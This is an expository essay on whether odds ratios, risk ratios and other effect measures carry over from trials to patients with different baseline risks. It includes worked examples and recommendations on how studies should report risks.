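Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR “portable” in meta-analysis?*, object that pooling trials of unrelated treatments can hide a correlation between baseline risk and the odds ratio among trials of the same treatment. They calculated this correlation within each of 40,243 meta-analyses in the Cochrane database, and in nearly half it was above 0.5 or below −0.5. It was usually negative, so trials with lower baseline risks tended to have higher odds ratios.

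Their objection to the pooling is sound, but their figures overstate the problem. They included meta-analyses with as few as three trials, and with three trials a rank correlation stronger than 0.5 occurs by chance a third of the time. Chance also tends to make the correlation negative, because when few people in a control group happen to fall ill, the baseline risk looks low and the odds ratio looks high.

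A later reply, *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (Xiao, Chu and colleagues, 2021), makes the stronger point that Doi and colleagues' mathematical argument is circular. Doi and colleagues assume a constant odds ratio, vary the baseline risk and observe that the risk ratio changes. One could equally assume a constant risk ratio and observe that the odds ratio changes. In the stroke example, a constant risk ratio of 0.6 gives an odds ratio of 0.60 at the lower baseline and 0.55 at the higher one. Xiao and colleagues examined how both measures relate to baseline risk in 20,198 meta-analyses and concluded that neither is portable everywhere.

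Doi and colleagues have one good argument against the risk ratio. As *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) restates it, an odds ratio can stay constant at any baseline risk, but a risk ratio may not be able to, because risks can't exceed 100%. For example, a risk ratio of 2 would turn a baseline risk of 60% into 120%. But this problem arises only for treatments that raise risk, and for those Sheps's rule uses the survival ratio, which never gives an impossible risk.

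The odds ratio has another defect, called non-collapsibility. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 40% in one half of a population and from 60% to 80% in the other. The odds ratio is 2.67 in each half, but overall the chance rises from 40% to 60%, and the odds ratio is 2.25. So even when the odds ratio is the same in every subgroup, the overall figure from a trial won't apply to a population with a different mix of people. The risk difference is 20 percentage points in both halves and overall.

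Huitfeldt and colleagues prove a related result. Adjusting for everything that determines how people respond to a treatment can make the odds ratio equal in two populations and in the two combined only if the treatment has no effect, or if the risk with treatment is the same in both populations and so is the risk without it. In the second case, every other measure is equal too. The odds ratio could still be roughly constant for some other reason, but researchers can't justify assuming this from how common susceptible people are.

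The dispute continues in practical guidance. *Around the EQUATOR With Clin‐STAR*, a guide for researchers who review studies of ageing, recommends the odds ratio "due to its portability" but warns that readers often mistake it for a risk ratio.

### Recent evidence on carrying effects over

Researchers in 2026 have mostly stopped looking for one measure that is always stable and instead study what each measure requires. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) considers models that assume a constant odds ratio within groups of similar patients. In these models, a characteristic that changes only the baseline risk still changes the risk difference and the risk ratio, so an analyst who needs the number of cases averted has to know the baseline risk in the population the model describes.

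The same problem affects hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an outcome occurs in two groups over time. *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026), which studies hormone treatment for breast cancer, explains that overall hazard ratios can differ between populations that respond identically to treatment, just because one has more patients with a poor outlook. A risk ratio that is constant across patients doesn't have this problem. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) notes that analysts most often use hazard ratios and odds ratios to compare drugs tested in separate trials after adjusting for differences between the patients. The overall values of these measures generally apply only to the population they came from.

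*Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026) shows how much the choice of method can matter with real data. It applies the results of a US trial of lung cancer screening by low-dose CT scan to the population of a national health survey. One analysis multiplies the survey population's own six-year risk by the trial's risk ratio. The other assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same risks in the trial and in the population.

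| Method | Risk without CT screening | Risk with it | Reduction (95% interval) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local baseline and trial's risk ratio | 15.0% | 13.7% | 1.23 points (0.04 to 2.41) | 0.92 |
| Same risks for people with the same characteristics | 8.7% | 8.0% | 0.62 points (0.01 to 1.23) | 0.92 |

The first method implies screening about 81 people to prevent one case of the outcome, and the second about 161. A planner who requires a risk reduction of at least 1 percentage point would fund screening on the first estimate and reject it on the second. The risk without CT screening was 15.0% in the survey and about 6.8% in the trial's control group. Adjusting for recorded characteristics closed less than a quarter of that gap, so the second method's baseline was far too low. Trial participants were probably healthier in ways that nobody recorded.

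That is a good reason to measure the baseline locally, but the reduction of 1.23 points is right only if the trial's risk ratio holds in a population with more than twice the risk. The interval around the estimate is also so wide that the difference between the two methods' reductions isn't statistically significant.

### When the risk difference is known but the risks are not

Huitfeldt and colleagues objected to relying on the risk difference because anyone who knows the correct one usually knows both risks already. Otherwise, they add, one would have to know that the risk difference is stable from patient to patient, and they see no reason to assume this just because it would be convenient.

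This is usually right, because a doctor who calculates p1 from the patient's baseline risk and a risk ratio knows both risks before calculating the difference. But there are exceptions, and they matter in practice.

The main exception is rare side effects. If a drug causes a side effect in a fixed share of the people who would otherwise escape it, the rise in risk is that share times (1 − p0), where p0 is the baseline risk. This rise varies by at most a tenth for any p0 between zero and 10%. A doctor who doesn't know a patient's baseline risk of myocarditis can still say that the vaccine adds about 0.0027 percentage points, provided susceptibility is unrelated to that baseline. Huitfeldt and colleagues endorse this approximation and trace it to earlier advice in evidence-based medicine to individualise treatment using relative benefits and absolute harms.

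Another exception is a treatment that affects only one cause of a broad outcome. A drug that prevents only coronary deaths lowers a patient's total risk of death by almost as many percentage points as it lowers the risk of coronary death. The drop in total risk is slightly smaller because someone saved from a heart attack may die of something else in the same period. The patient needs to know the coronary risks but can ignore the chance of dying from cancer or in an accident.

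If an abstract gives only a risk difference, a reader who resembles the participants can use the threshold rule to decide without looking up the risk in each group.

The rule also shows how precisely someone needs to know their baseline risk. The simvastatin patient with a threshold of 1 point only needs to know whether their baseline risk of death is above the 8.2% worked out earlier. The choice is the same at 12% as at 20%, so a rough estimate is often enough.

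### From a trial to a decision

Parkkinen and Huitfeldt and colleagues recommend broadly the same procedure for applying a trial's result to someone else.

1. Estimate the baseline risk of the patient or population directly, from local records or a risk calculator. This requires only observations of the outcome in similar untreated people.
2. Choose the measure most likely to be stable given how the treatment works, and calculate it from the trial's two risks. Adjust it for anything that changes people's response to the treatment and is more common in one group than in the other.
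3. Combine the two to get the risk under treatment.
4. Use both risks in the decision, along with the costs and utilities.

The table gives the formula for the third step. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) calls such a formula an effect function.

| Measure carried over | Risk under treatment |
|---|---|
| Risk difference (as a reduction) | p0 − RD |
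| Risk ratio | p0 × RR |
| Survival ratio | 1 − (1 − p0) × SR |
| Odds ratio | p0 × OR / (1 − p0 + p0 × OR) |

Suppose that in a trial, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack from 10% to 8% and raises the risk of a serious bleed from 1% to 2%. A patient has a baseline risk of 5% for a heart attack and 6% for a bleed, and considers a bleed half as bad as a heart attack. Assume that the two harms can be added together.

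| Method | Heart attack | Bleed | Net benefit, in points of heart attack risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheps's rule | 5% to 4% | 6% to 6.95% | 1.0 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| Risk ratio for both | 5% to 4% | 6% to 12% | 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0 |
| Trial's risk differences for both | 5% to 3% | 6% to 7% | 2.0 − 0.5 = +1.5 |

If the patient doesn't mind taking the tablets, they should take the drug under Sheps's rule but would refuse it if they used risk ratios alone. If they find the tablets as bad as a 1-percentage-point rise in heart attack risk, they should refuse the drug under Sheps's rule but would accept it if they used the trial's risk differences. When the answer depends on the method, the doctor should look more closely at how the drug causes bleeding and whether patients prone to bleeding are also more sensitive to the drug.

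Someone choosing between two drugs from separate trials has to follow the procedure for each drug. Parkkinen would estimate the patient's own risk under each trial's control treatment and then apply the corresponding drug's effect to it, whereas Jäntgen takes the control groups' risks from the trials.

### What studies should report

No single effect measure gives every reader what this procedure requires. A reader who knows their own baseline risk can use a risk ratio for the benefit of a preventive drug. But a risk ratio of 3.2 for a side effect is of little use by itself, because readers need the study's baseline risk to convert it into a survival ratio. They also need the placebo group's risk to convert the vaccine's absolute reduction of 0.84 percentage points into its relative reduction of 95%. Studies should therefore report the risk in each group, for both benefits and side effects,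 so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need. Parkkinen recommends this because readers need to apply effects to other people, and Jäntgen because they need to compare trials.

Published studies have often fallen far short of this. Sprenger and Stegenga cite a 2012 survey by King, Harper and Young, who found that 75% of a large sample of medical and epidemiological articles gave only relative measures. Some of those may have been case-control studies, which usually can't estimate risks at all. But journals also encouraged the habit, as when a 1998 editorial in the *British Medical Journal* told authors to report relative risks unless they had a convincing argument for something else. CONSORT asks trials to report both an absolute and a relative measure, and the 2025 edition keeps that request. If trials complied, readers would usually have enough to work with for the participants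 as a whole.

Readers also need to know whether the effect changes with baseline risk. Xiao and colleagues recommend that meta-analyses report an overall average and also the effect at several levels of baseline risk, estimated by modelling both groups' risks together. In their example of sumatriptan trials for migraine, the odds ratio, risk ratio and risk difference all varied strongly with baseline risk, so any single average would mislead some patients. Individual trials are usually too small to give reliable estimates for each subgroup, but if they reported both risks by subgroup, later researchers could pool the figures and test which measure is most stable.

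### How readers understand the numbers

Readers can misinterpret even a complete report. According to Sprenger and Stegenga, several experiments since the early 1990s have found that doctors are more likely to prescribe a drug, and patients to accept it, when they see its effect in relative terms. Misunderstanding probably explains part of this, since nearly half of the patients in the study by Malenka and colleagues misread a relative reduction even though they knew the baseline risk.

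It would therefore be better to give both risks than to print the baseline next to a relative reduction and leave the calculation to readers. Meder and colleagues cite studies from 2006 and 2009 in which lay people preferred this format, which shows how many people would get the disease with treatment and how many would get it without. A preference for a format is weaker evidence than better understanding or better choices, but it does suggest that two numbers aren't too many for most readers.

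Both risks also need to be calculated for the reader's own baseline risk. A health worker with a 10% risk of infection who sees the vaccine trial's risks of 0.88% without the vaccine and 0.04% with it could reasonably conclude that vaccination would make little difference, although it would cut their own risk from 10% to 0.5%. Meder and colleagues propose experiments to test whether readers can make this adjustment themselves, by showing them real trial data and asking them to predict the effect at other baseline risks. Until there is good evidence that they can, doctors and the designers of decision aids should make it for them.
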